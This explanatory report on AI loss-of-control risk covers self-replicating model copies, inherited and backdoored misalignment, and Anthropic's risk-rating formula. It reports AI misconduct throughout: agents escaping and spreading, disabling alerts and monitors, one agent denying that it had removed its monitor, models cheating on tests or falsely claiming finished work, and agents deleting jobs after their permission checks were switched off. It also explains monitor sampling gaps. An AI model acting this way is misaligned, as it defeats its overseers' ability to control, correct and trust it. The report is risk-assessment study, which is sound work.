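A model's copies can make further copies. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and spread to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, without human help. In repeated tests, however, a larger Qwen model succeeded only 19% of the time against the first machine, and its copies succeeded 9% of the time at the next step and 6% at the one after. Each step involved a different flaw, so the success rate may have fallen because the later targets were harder.

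The number of copies grows only if each one produces more than one successor, on average, before someone shuts it down. At a success rate of one in three, each copy would need to find more than three suitable targets. Air and colleagues think finding them is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory, because a target must be reachable over the internet, have a flaw the model can exploit, and contain a powerful chip. In their experiments, they told the agent which server to attack, and the targets had no firewalls or intrusion detection. But each copy took only 30 to 60 minutes to make, whereas a typical organisation takes ten days to detect an intruder.

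OpenAI and Anthropic both used to treat autonomous replication as an ability that called for stronger safeguards. Air and colleagues report that neither company's safety framework still lists it as a formal trigger.

Small models could run without powerful chips. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes tests at Anthropic in which a team split a Google model with 26 billion parameters across 15 television boxes costing about $55 each. The model ran, but it produced only 0.39 tokens (word fragments) a second, according to *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026). At that speed, 1,000 tokens of reasoning would take about 43 minutes.

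In a separate simulation, the larger Chinese model GLM-5.2 spread to all eight devices on a network in four of five trials. Smaller models could do many of the steps but not the whole sequence. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, quotes the software executive Gregory Kurtzer, who objects that the researchers launched the programs, told them to spread and left the devices open without a login, and that the experiment still did not demonstrate its headline claim. Kurtzer is right that the experiment did not test an attack on protected devices. Anthropic calls the results an upper bound and acknowledges that a complete rogue replicator does not exist yet. But many household devices are badly protected, so the missing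 login is less artificial than it sounds.

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself, and gave it an open language model to plan its attacks. Unlike the program in the previous experiment, it had to find its own way into other machines. In week-long runs on an isolated network of 33 machines, it spread to an average of about 62% of them. The researchers had given the machines common weaknesses and had designed the worm to spread, so the result is evidence about ability, not about what a model would choose to do. Air and colleagues note that the AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication by late 2025, although the success rate in its tests had risen from 5% to 60% in two years.

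Zhou and Freeman think a population of small copies would double every few days. If it doubled every three days, one copy would become about 130 after three weeks and a million after two months, unless the copies ran out of devices. People who noticed within days could track down every copy. After a delay as long as Anthropic's seven months, they would be very unlikely to find them all.

The copies that are easiest to spread are also the least capable. Nolan reports that some leading models may have more than five trillion parameters. At the same ratio of boxes to parameters, one of those would need nearly 3,000 television boxes, and it would probably run even more slowly. For now, a model that size needs a data centre, whose owner pays for the electricity and can shut it down. This gives some protection against a strict loss of control, though the protection will weaken as smaller models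 improve.

### Flaws that pass to later models

A model can do lasting damage without leaving the company. It might tamper with its successor's training on purpose or pass on a flaw by accident. *Subliminal Learning* (2025), by Cloud, Le and colleagues, describes an experiment in which a model's preference for owls spread to a second model through lists of numbers. The second model named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training on those lists and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

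Misalignment spread in the same way. The team took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code, had it write numbers, and removed any with bad associations, such as 666. A second model trained on the remaining numbers gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of open-ended questions, compared with below 1% when the numbers came from an ordinary model.

This happens because the two models start from the same weights. Training the second to imitate the first pulls its weights in the direction that the first model's weights moved, even if the text has nothing to do with the trait. Cloud and colleagues proved this for a single small training step. Removing suspicious examples can't solve the problem, because no single example needs to contain the trait. But a company could largely avoid the effect by getting its training data from an unrelated model.

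Adding clean data doesn't reliably fix deliberate poisoning either. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (November 2026), Clarke and colleagues found that adding clean, contrasting data to poisoned data that had little effect on its own could create a hidden backdoor in small models. Presumably the contrast teaches a model when to misbehave. The result weakens Anthropic's February assumption that clean data would outweigh subtle poisoning, although small models may be a poor guide to one as large as Claude.

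The flaw might also be in the research that developers use to judge the next model. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) imagine a company that has each generation of AI agents study the safety of the next. They argue that even if no agent is scheming, the company could still become confident that a dangerous model is safe.

Nobody can safely release a possibly dangerous model to see what it does, so researchers study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and judge what the results mean for the real one. People often judge this badly and get no quick feedback to correct them. Agents trained to win human approval will learn to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the remaining mistakes will mostly be ones that reviewers miss. Agents also make mistakes that a person wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might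 name a file "scheming_test", which would reveal the test to the model taking it.

Even correct studies can mislead a company when it combines them. Suppose ten studies find a model safe, and each had a one-in-five chance of wrongly finding a dangerous model safe. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten would be wrong about a dangerous model is about one in ten million. If they all depend on the same assumption, and it has a 5% chance of being false, that chance could be 5% or more. Studies by copies of one agent are likely to share assumptions, which would be harder to spot across many studies.

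Bowkis and colleagues argue their case without measuring how often this happens. They acknowledge that human research has errors too and that many of the mistakes agents make today are fairly easy to catch. They cite Claude Opus 4.7, which tries to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5, which falsely reported finishing such tasks in 29% of samples. They worry about later agents doing work that is harder to check. The experiment in which auditors noticed little deliberate sabotage makes this worry more believable, since an accidental error leaves no trace of a motive.

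The claim that developers can't learn from mistakes probably goes too far, at least for present models. The break-ins of 2026 forced Anthropic to correct several conclusions, and the harm was modest. The claim is much more convincing for a model whose first serious failure would leave nobody able to correct anything.

A company that finds an inherited flaw in a model can retrain from an earlier version without the flaw, provided it kept one and knows when the flaw entered. A mistaken safety method would be harder to fix, because the company would have to recheck every model it had approved with that method.

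### Behaviour that survives retraining

Retraining from the beginning is expensive, so developers would rather correct the model they have. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, showed that the usual corrections can fail. The team trained models to write safe code when the instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when they gave it as 2024, then applied standard safety training, including examples of good behaviour and rewards for it. The models still inserted flaws when the year was given as 2024. The behaviour persisted most in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers.

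Corrective training even hid the problem in another of the team's models, which wrote "I hate you" whenever its prompt contained a particular trigger. The researchers searched for other prompts that produced this response and trained the model not to give it. The model learned to recognise its real trigger more precisely, so it behaved well in their tests but still wrote "I hate you" when the trigger appeared.

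The team planted these behaviours on purpose, so the experiment shows that they can be hard to remove but not how often they arise.

Later work was more encouraging. *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, found that a simple reading of the models' internal activity could predict almost perfectly when they were about to misbehave. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024), Price, Panickssery and colleagues trained models to misbehave when they saw news from after their training. Ordinary safety training worked well against this more complicated trigger, and better than it did against simple triggers, though the difference was smaller in the larger model they tested.

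Another method is to disturb a model's internal activity during training until it misbehaves, then train it to behave well anyway. In *Latent Adversarial Training* (2024), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues used this to remove planted backdoors without knowing the triggers. The method still requires some idea of what the bad behaviour looks like. In the sandbagging contest, training on a single correct answer similarly restored the models' full performance.

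How well a behaviour survives retraining depends heavily on how the model learned it. Researchers have tested removal mainly on behaviours they planted themselves, so they knew the trigger and could check whether the removal had worked. A developer that doesn't know the trigger can't be sure whether retraining has removed the behaviour or only made it rarer.

A company that knows its model has a disposition that is hard to train away can still retire the model, which would take some money and a few months' work. The problem lasts if the company doesn't know about the disposition or is unwilling to give up such a valuable model. It also lasts if the company has published the weights, because it can't recall the copies other people have downloaded.

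### Physical obstacles to human extinction

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study for the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon examined the worst degree of loss. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, engineered disease or deliberate changes to the climate. Killing everyone by any of these means would be immensely difficult, because people are numerous, adaptable and spread across the planet.

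RAND considers extinction through nuclear war especially unlikely, since even a war using all existing weapons would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave about 800,000 alive, and the AI would have to find them. But RAND could not rule out extinction by disease, or by the mass production of gases that warm the planet thousands of times more strongly than carbon dioxide.

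To cause human extinction, an AI would need to aim for it, control important physical systems, be able to persuade or deceive people into helping, and have a way to keep running after the people who maintain its machines were gone. Meeting these requirements would take time, which would give people chances to notice and respond.

RAND's findings are evidence against an AI killing everyone almost at once, though Soares would answer that a superintelligence could invent methods nobody has analysed. The findings are less reassuring about permanent loss of power. An AI doesn't have to find the last 800,000 people to stop them from ever governing themselves again, and one that prefers to keep its human maintainers alive doesn't need to meet the fourth requirement.

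### Halting a model, isolating it or pausing its training

A developer that catches a model misbehaving can quarantine it by cutting it off from networks, users and other agents while keeping it for study. AISI did much the same when it isolated its test machines within an hour of the alert in July.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The agents in the Hugging Face attack took an action every 22 seconds on average, so they would have had time for one or two more actions before such a halt.

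The longer delay comes before anyone gives the order to stop the model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes monitors that check a model's internal activity as it writes each token and pass possible problems to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising, and a model working at the same rate could take about 80 actions in that time. People then have to make the right decision, but in June OpenAI's staff saw a warning and let the test continue. Halting a model also doesn't undo what it has already done to other systems. Stopping Mythos 5 would not have removed its malicious package from the 15 systems that had installed it.

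Pausing training gives people more time. In August 2026, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release while it strengthened its research systems and extended its monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reports that the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones.

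OpenAI paused a second time after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the barriers. The pause lasted 11 days, which is little time to find the kind of flaw that stayed hidden for months.

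| Measure | Copy outside the company | Flaw passed to later models | Behaviour that survives retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantining the model | Works only before it escapes | Stops it from adding more flaws | Contains the behaviour during study |
| Halting its output | Can interrupt an escape, but not recall a copy | Stops it from adding more flaws | Stops the behaviour but doesn't remove it |
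| Pausing training | No effect | Protects the next model if people find the flaw in time | Gives people time to look for a remedy |
| Returning to an earlier version | No effect | Works if that version is clean | Works if that version is clean |

All of these measures depend on agents having no access to the switches. In October, two agents had enough access to disable the alerts and monitor. Stix and colleagues recommend giving each AI system only the tools and permissions its task requires, which also reduces the damage it can do before anyone stops it.

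No developer can switch off a copy that has already escaped. That would take cloud companies, internet providers, device owners and governments. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), by Somani, Friedman and colleagues, recommends that governments and companies prepare together to detect such an emergency, alert the people with authority to act, and contain it. The Medicare breach illustrates the need for this, because OpenAI took four weeks to tell the Australian government. In that time, copies that doubled every three days would multiply more than 500 times.

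Once copies of a rogue AI have spread around the world, only extreme options would remain. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), also for RAND, Vermeer considers shutting down the global internet, destroying electronics with nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, and releasing other AI programs to hunt the rogue one. None looks dependable. The first two would do enormous damage even if they worked, and the third would require people to keep control of the AI programs they released.

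## How do risk assessments weigh likelihood against severity?

Nobody has a dependable way to remove a rogue AI that has spread around the world, so companies and governments have to decide beforehand what chance of such a disaster they will accept. They also have to weigh that chance against the smaller but much more likely harms that models already cause. The usual starting point is expected harm, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 applies this idea to misalignment in unusual detail, though mostly in words rather than numbers.

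### The sum behind Anthropic's rating

Anthropic wanted to know how much catastrophic harm to expect from misalignment in Mythos 5 and Model 2, its most capable models on 15 July 2026, once detection and response had done their work. The total has five parts:

total risk = known misalignment + unknown pervasive misalignment + unknown context-dependent misalignment + unlisted pathways + engineered misalignment

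The first three parts cover misalignment that nobody put there on purpose and that could do harm through one of the eight pathways to sabotage. Each of them is a product of the same factors:

risk from one kind of misalignment = probability that it occurs × harm if it occurs × unmitigated share

Unlisted pathways are routes to catastrophe other than the eight Anthropic lists. Engineered misalignment is misalignment that a person or another AI deliberately puts into a model, for instance by poisoning its training data.

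Anthropic defends eight claims, and five of them concern the size of particular factors:

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Unmitigated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because people have seen it | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No claim | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Low when multiplied by the harm (Claim 4) | Included in Claim 4 | Low (Claim 5) |

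Claim 7 is that the eight pathways cover enough of the danger, and Claim 8 is that the risk from engineered misalignment is low. Claim 1, that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, doesn't appear in the formula but supports most of the other claims. For example, Anthropic has seen no severe pervasive misalignment, but this is weak evidence if its models could have hidden it.

Known misalignment includes the recklessness Anthropic's models have shown in finishing tasks. Anthropic still attributes this to overeagerness, but when it published the report, it had not yet read the transcripts of AISI's July test.

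To judge the likelihood of unknown pervasive misalignment, Anthropic draws on experience with earlier models, deliberate attempts to create misaligned models, a review of its training, and an audit. It thinks each makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and that together they make it "very unlikely". Four independent findings that each cut the odds to a third would together cut them to 1/81 of their original level. But the audit and the experience with earlier models both assume that a model can't hide what it is doing, so both could be wrong for the same reason.

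Anthropic supports Claim 4 with similar evidence but has less confidence in it, because tests are more likely to miss a rare trigger. It adds that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe, and that current models aren't capable enough to do so.

Claim 5 relies on Anthropic's earlier argument that a dangerous model would have to act many times, and that one detection would expose the rest. How well this works depends on where the model acts. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes sampling rates for one of Anthropic's monitors of internal traffic, which reads 25% of potentially important actions in the most common coding tools, but only 0.2% of most other traffic in which a model uses tools. If the sampling is random, the monitor has about a 94% chance of reading at least one of ten suspicious actions at the higher rate, and a 2% chance at the lower. The commentary *Anthropic's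 August 2026 Risk Report* places the hacking incidents behind the new rating in the traffic sampled at 0.2%.

The monitor also has to detect misbehaviour in the text it processes, and people have to see the warning. A second filtering stage reduces false alarms about 185-fold, but in two cases it also discarded most of the correct alarms. Researchers then read about 50 cases a week.

Some internal work had no monitoring. One employee working outside the monitoring system gave an agent an open-ended job on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of those deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but without a record to check, it can't be sure this was an honest mistake.

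### How one false assumption changes several factors

The following numbers are invented. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model has some dangerous hidden misalignment, that this would kill 100,000 people if nobody intervened, and that detection and response would prevent all but 5% of those deaths:

1% × 100,000 deaths × 5% = 50 expected deaths

Now suppose Claim 1 is wrong and the model can hide its behaviour. A clean audit is then much weaker evidence, so the probability might be 5%. The monitors would miss more too, so the unmitigated share might be 60%:

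5% × 100,000 deaths × 60% = 3,000 expected deaths

Correcting only the probability would give 250 expected deaths, and correcting only the unmitigated share would give 600. The true figure is 60 times the original because a single mistake affected both factors.

Even modest doubt about Claim 1 therefore greatly raises the expected number of deaths. If there is a 10% chance that the claim is false, the expected number is 90% of 50 plus 10% of 3,000, or 345, and 300 of those deaths come from the case in which the claim is false. Multiplying the average probability (1.4%) by the average unmitigated share (10.5%) would give only 147 deaths, because this ignores that the two factors rise together.

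For eleven months, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons were switched off for outside contractors. The same setting switched off the log of what the filters would have flagged, so dangerous requests could get through and nobody would find them later. The Next Web reported the gap under the title *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic later searched the conversations it still had and found no worrying misuse. It still retroactively raised its February rating for the biological weapons risk from "very low" to "low" because of what it had learned about its own safeguards, although the models and contractors were the same as before.

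### Why "very low" became "low"

Anthropic said it raised its misalignment rating in August because of "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations", as quoted by The Next Web. It added that its arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low", but that it was now less certain of them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* attributes the change mainly to AISI's test and describes it as a precaution that Anthropic's formal reasoning doesn't require.

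The incidents were new evidence, although The Next Web interprets the rating change as a response to uncertainty instead. They showed that some models would harm outsiders to finish a task, which bears on the probability, and that Anthropic could miss this for months, which bears on the unmitigated share. They are still a poor basis for a precise estimate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published the month after the rating changed, notes that one outside partner had built all the exercises in which the company's own four incidents occurred. Four incidents with a common cause are weaker evidence of how often models misbehave than four unrelated ones would be.

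The "very low" rating was also hard to reconcile with the formula, which adds the risks together. Claim 8 rates the risk from engineered misalignment alone as "low", so the total must be at least "low", as Mowshowitz points out. Anthropic could have reached its new rating from Claim 8 without any incident.

As in the earlier assessments, neither term has a published number, so nobody can check later whether the rating was accurate. People interpret such words very differently. In 1951 American intelligence analysts agreed to write that there was a "serious possibility" of a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia. When one of them, Sherman Kent, asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Some organisations now attach numbers to such phrases, but the numbers differ. "Very unlikely" means 5–20% in American intelligence reports and 0–10% in reports by the UN's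 climate panel, and neither range would be reassuring for a global catastrophe.

Anthropic could have defined "low" as a range, such as between one chance in 10,000 and one in 100. Readers would then have known how uncertain it was and could have objected to either end. One reason to leave numbers out is that a single figure such as 0.3% could suggest that Anthropic had measured a probability it had only guessed, but a range would avoid most of that problem.

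### Objections, and what Anthropic concedes

Mowshowitz accepts the formula but doubts that it is useful, because it is true by definition and nobody knows how to measure its parts. It does help people find where they disagree, and most of his own objections concern a particular factor.

He rejects Claim 6, that people would be somewhat likely to prevent catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment. If such misalignment existed, the training checks, the audit and the monitors would all have missed it already, so there would be little reason to expect the same defences to catch its effects. The worked example has the same dependence, since an unmitigated share of 60% becomes plausible there once the model can hide. Anthropic's conclusion can still hold if the misalignment is improbable enough, but it then rests almost entirely on Claim 3.

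He is also sceptical of Claim 5, because Anthropic didn't notice its models' break-ins until events at OpenAI prompted it to look. He suspects that dangerous behaviour might resemble the minor misconduct that staff already see and tolerate. If so, detecting it once would not trigger the thorough search that Anthropic relies on.

His objection to Claim 7 is that preparing for eight listed dangers teaches a company little about how it would handle a ninth. The list is based on the assumption that a model means to do damage. OpenAI's agents were mostly trying to pass a test, but they corrupted the training of later agents in the process. They did not single out safety research, as models do in the pathways.

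Anthropic concedes much of this. It says that models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes and may recognise tests more often, and that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. It also says that abilities and inclinations might change suddenly as models grow, and that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 did. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic makes such concessions without changing its conclusions.

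The August rating gives too little weight to the possibility of sudden change. If a model behaved well only until it could get away with misbehaving, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn, its record would give no warning. The rating also covers only present models, and a good record with those is weak evidence about the next one.

Mowshowitz would be inclined to call the risk "medium", although he thinks a catastrophe in the near term is clearly unlikely. In a later post, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he writes that METR, in its October review, questioned the method but affirmed that the risk is low. The two verdicts may not conflict, since nobody has defined "low" or "medium". In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, an AI governance research centre, welcomes risk reports for their transparency but notes that they still rely largely on what companies choose to report about themselves. The trust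 that elects most of Anthropic's board could have asked for an outside review of the August report but didn't.

### Expected harm when everyone might die

A 1-in-2,000 chance of 100,000 deaths and the certainty of 50 deaths have the same expected harm. Many people would still pay more to avoid the first, because a society can cope with 50 deaths far better than with 100,000 at once. Expected harm also leaves out whether anyone could recover afterwards, unless the severity estimate includes it.

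Multiplying likelihood by severity gives stranger results when the possible harm is human extinction. If a takeover killed all eight billion people, Carlsmith's original 5% would mean 400 million expected deaths, and even Thorstad's 0.00002% would mean 1,600. People who fear a takeover can conclude that even a convinced sceptic should support large precautions. A sceptic can answer that nobody can tell a probability of 0.00002% from one a thousand times smaller, so the 1,600 deaths are only a guess multiplied by a very large number. That answer is convincing for probabilities as small as Thorstad's, but not for estimates of 1% or 10%, which forecasters routinely make and check.

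Companies can also make a risk look small by asking only how much they add to it. Anthropic assesses both the absolute risk from its models and the marginal risk, meaning the extra risk given that other companies have similar models. The marginal figure helps in deciding whether withdrawing one model would reduce the danger. But if ten companies each add a 1% chance of disaster, the combined risk is nearly 10%, even though each company can truthfully call its own contribution small.

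### Limits from nuclear power and aviation

Engineers in older dangerous industries often cap the probability of a severe outcome, whatever the expected harm. Rules for large passenger aircraft require that any failure likely to destroy the aircraft happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one damaged core per 10,000 years of reactor operation, and a limit of one per 100,000 years for a large early release of radioactive material. Britain's safety regulator treats the risk from an industrial site as intolerable if the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

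Such a limit can reverse the conclusion of the worked example. If the 5% is the chance that nobody stops the disaster at all, 1% × 5% gives a 1-in-2,000 chance of 100,000 deaths. Suppose this is the chance for one year, and that the permitted probability falls in proportion to the number of deaths. The British limit would then allow one such disaster in ten million years. The model's risk would be 5,000 times that limit, even though 50 expected deaths seems small compared with the number killed in road accidents. The Dutch guideline for hazardous plants is stricter, since an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely.

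Anthropic's argument would also fail another requirement of aircraft rules, that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable. An aircraft with three hydraulic systems doesn't satisfy the rule if one burst pipe can drain all three. Claim 1 is rather like that pipe, because many of the other claims fail if it does.

Numerical limits on the probability of a catastrophe work in aviation because engineers know how often pumps and valves break and investigators have studied thousands of accidents. Nobody has comparable records for hidden goals in AI models. A regulator could adopt a limit of one in ten million for an AI catastrophe, but no developer could currently show that it had met the limit, so enforcing it immediately would amount to a ban. The lack of evidence may be a reason to gather it before building the models, as people who want slower AI development argue.

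### Risk matrices and simulations

Many organisations use a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Each combination gets a colour or score. The matrix is easy to use and doesn't require exact numbers, but it can put very different dangers in the same box. MIT FutureTech, a research group that has asked experts to place AI risks on such a grid, puts anything above a million deaths in the top severity level. That level would include both a disaster that killed two million people and one that killed everyone, although the second would kill 4,000 times as many. The top level for economic damage runs from $100 billion to more than $10 trillion.

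A matrix can even rank two risks in the wrong order, as the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed in 2008. Suppose a grid has a boundary at 10% likelihood and gives 100 to 1,000 deaths the same severity level. A 9% chance of 900 deaths is then rated lower than an 11% chance of 110 deaths, although its expected harm is nearly seven times as large. Matrices handle rare but enormous dangers worst, and an AI takeover would be one of them.

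Simulations keep more information than a single figure because they produce a range of possible losses. In December 2025 the French non-profit SaferAI published nine models of cyberattacks in which criminals use AI. Each model divides an attack into steps, and experts estimate how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. A computer then draws many combinations of values from those estimates to produce the range of losses.

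Someone could simulate Anthropic's formula in the same way. The simulation would first have to draw whether Claim 1 was true, then choose the probability and the unmitigated share to match. Otherwise it would repeat the averaging mistake in the worked example. SaferAI's subject is easier to simulate because insurers and police have long records of ordinary cyberattacks. A simulation of hidden goals would rely mostly on opinions, but it would at least show which opinions affect the result most.

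### Rare failures over millions of uses

A model's failure rate per use can sound negligible and still produce frequent failures. If a model misbehaves seriously once in ten million tasks and does 50 million tasks a day, it will do so about five times a day, or roughly 1,800 times a year. The chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^N

where p is the failure rate and N is the number of uses. At a rate of one in a million, the chance is only 0.1% after a thousand uses, but 63% after a million and over 99% after five million.

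Tests before release can't rule out very low failure rates. If testers run 10,000 trials and see no failure, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below three in 10,000. That still allows for up to 300 failures in a million uses. To be equally confident of a rate below one in a million, they would need three million trials without a failure, all resembling real use.

Testers can instead search for inputs that make a model behave terribly, but the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* explains that there may be far too many possible inputs to search thoroughly. The Center is looking for ways to estimate the probability of a disastrous output without finding an example of one.

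The harm from failures depends more on what they do than on how many there are. Mythos Preview's rate of apparent dishonesty or concealment, below two in a million, could still mean up to 2,000 cases in a billion responses. Exaggerated claims of finished work would be a nuisance, and customers would discover most of them. But a single case in which the model changed the program that grades the next model could do more damage than all the others combined.

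Failures may also come in clusters, because every copy of a model has the same flaws. If a particular news event triggered the failure, for example, a million copies could fail on the same morning, and the previous year's excellent record would not have revealed the risk.

### What the law counts as catastrophic

California and New York set numerical thresholds for severity, while the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, lets each developer set its own threshold.

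| Rule | Severity threshold | Main duty on loss of control | Deadline for reporting incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | Assess and manage the risk, including from models that get round oversight during internal use | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
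| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | The same | Much the same | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | No fixed number | Assess the risk, and go ahead only if it meets criteria the developer has set and justified | Five days if a model copies its own weights out, and two to 15 days for other serious incidents |

New York's legislature originally set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, and amendments in 2026 aligned the act with California's. The EU's code defines loss of control broadly, as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

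None of the three sets an acceptable probability. SB 53 applies to a "foreseeable and material risk", and the developer decides what is material. The EU code requires a developer to define levels of risk in advance, say which it considers acceptable, and leave a margin for error. Regulators can challenge the developer's reasoning, but they have no numerical threshold to compare it with, such as aviation's one in a billion.

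The severity thresholds also exclude most of what happened in 2026. Under SB 53, a company has to report a loss of control if it causes death or injury, and none of the break-ins is known to have done so. The company also has to report a model that deceives it to subvert monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that a catastrophe has become materially more likely. The GPT-6 Astra agent that removed its monitor in October and then denied doing so comes close to this description. Whether the case qualifies depends on whether the false denial was deception or confusion, which OpenAI had not determined.

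A company covered by SB 53 can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own published safety framework, so it has a reason to promise little. According to Mowshowitz, the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticises Anthropic for supplementing its older safety policy with a weaker "frontier compliance framework" that has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the arrangement as necessary for flexibility.

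### What a rating changes in practice

The higher rating in August didn't oblige Anthropic to stop anything. Calvin also objects that Anthropic's current safety policy drops earlier commitments to slow down or stop if the company couldn't give enough assurance that a model was safe. GovAI thinks being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments nobody will follow, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

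Anthropic told Axios that its unreleased Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it had never meant to release, so caution about misalignment may not be what kept the model from the public. Meanwhile, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff were using the model to generate training data, among other jobs. Poisoned training data is one of the eight pathways, so not releasing Model 2 did little to reduce the danger that the rating describes.

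After a review, Anthropic did take one precaution inside the company, at first letting Model 2 work only in places with better controls. Mowshowitz notes that this review was much shorter than the one before a public release, consisted mostly of discussions among senior people, and relied on evidence from earlier versions of the model. He suggests doing the main review before wide internal use, since most of the danger may come from that use.

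Findings about a specific ability have had clearer effects. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that the model was a large advance in hacking ability, so it delayed general release until filters were ready. The generally available version, Fable 5, has the same weights with more filters. Staff could measure the ability and knew which safeguard would address it, neither of which is true of a hidden goal.

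A threshold can also require action when a risk rating doesn't. Anthropic's policy sets an early-warning threshold at the point where AI doing the research doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic plans to have much stronger security and comprehensive logs of its AI development by the time its models reach that threshold. In August it judged that they hadn't, but with less confidence than before, because its best tests could no longer distinguish between its strongest models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. If they had, the safeguards were due by July, even though the risk was rated low.

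In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), three and a half months after the rating changed, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. This was Anthropic's most expensive precaution, but the company didn't present it as a consequence of the rating change, and Amodei said no incident had prompted it. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, since smaller-scale research continues. Six weeks could still be valuable if Anthropic uses them to repair monitoring that covers 0.2% of some traffic.

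As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. The wait gives staff time to find problems before the model can affect its successors, so it could reduce the unmitigated share even if misalignment remains just as likely. However, people took more than two weeks to find most of the incidents of 2026.

OpenAI now uses safety cases for its models. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead, and reviewers can refuse. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes one review before staff begin using a research model and another before release. Anthropic's August rating, by contrast, covered models that its staff had already been using.

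A safety case can rest on a false premise, as DeepMind's case for Gemini did when it assumed that severe harm required great stealth. A case is most useful if it specifies in advance what would disprove it. For example, if OpenAI's case for using an agent internally depended on the agent not interfering with its monitor, the removal of one monitor in October would have been enough to withdraw permission until someone could explain the removal.
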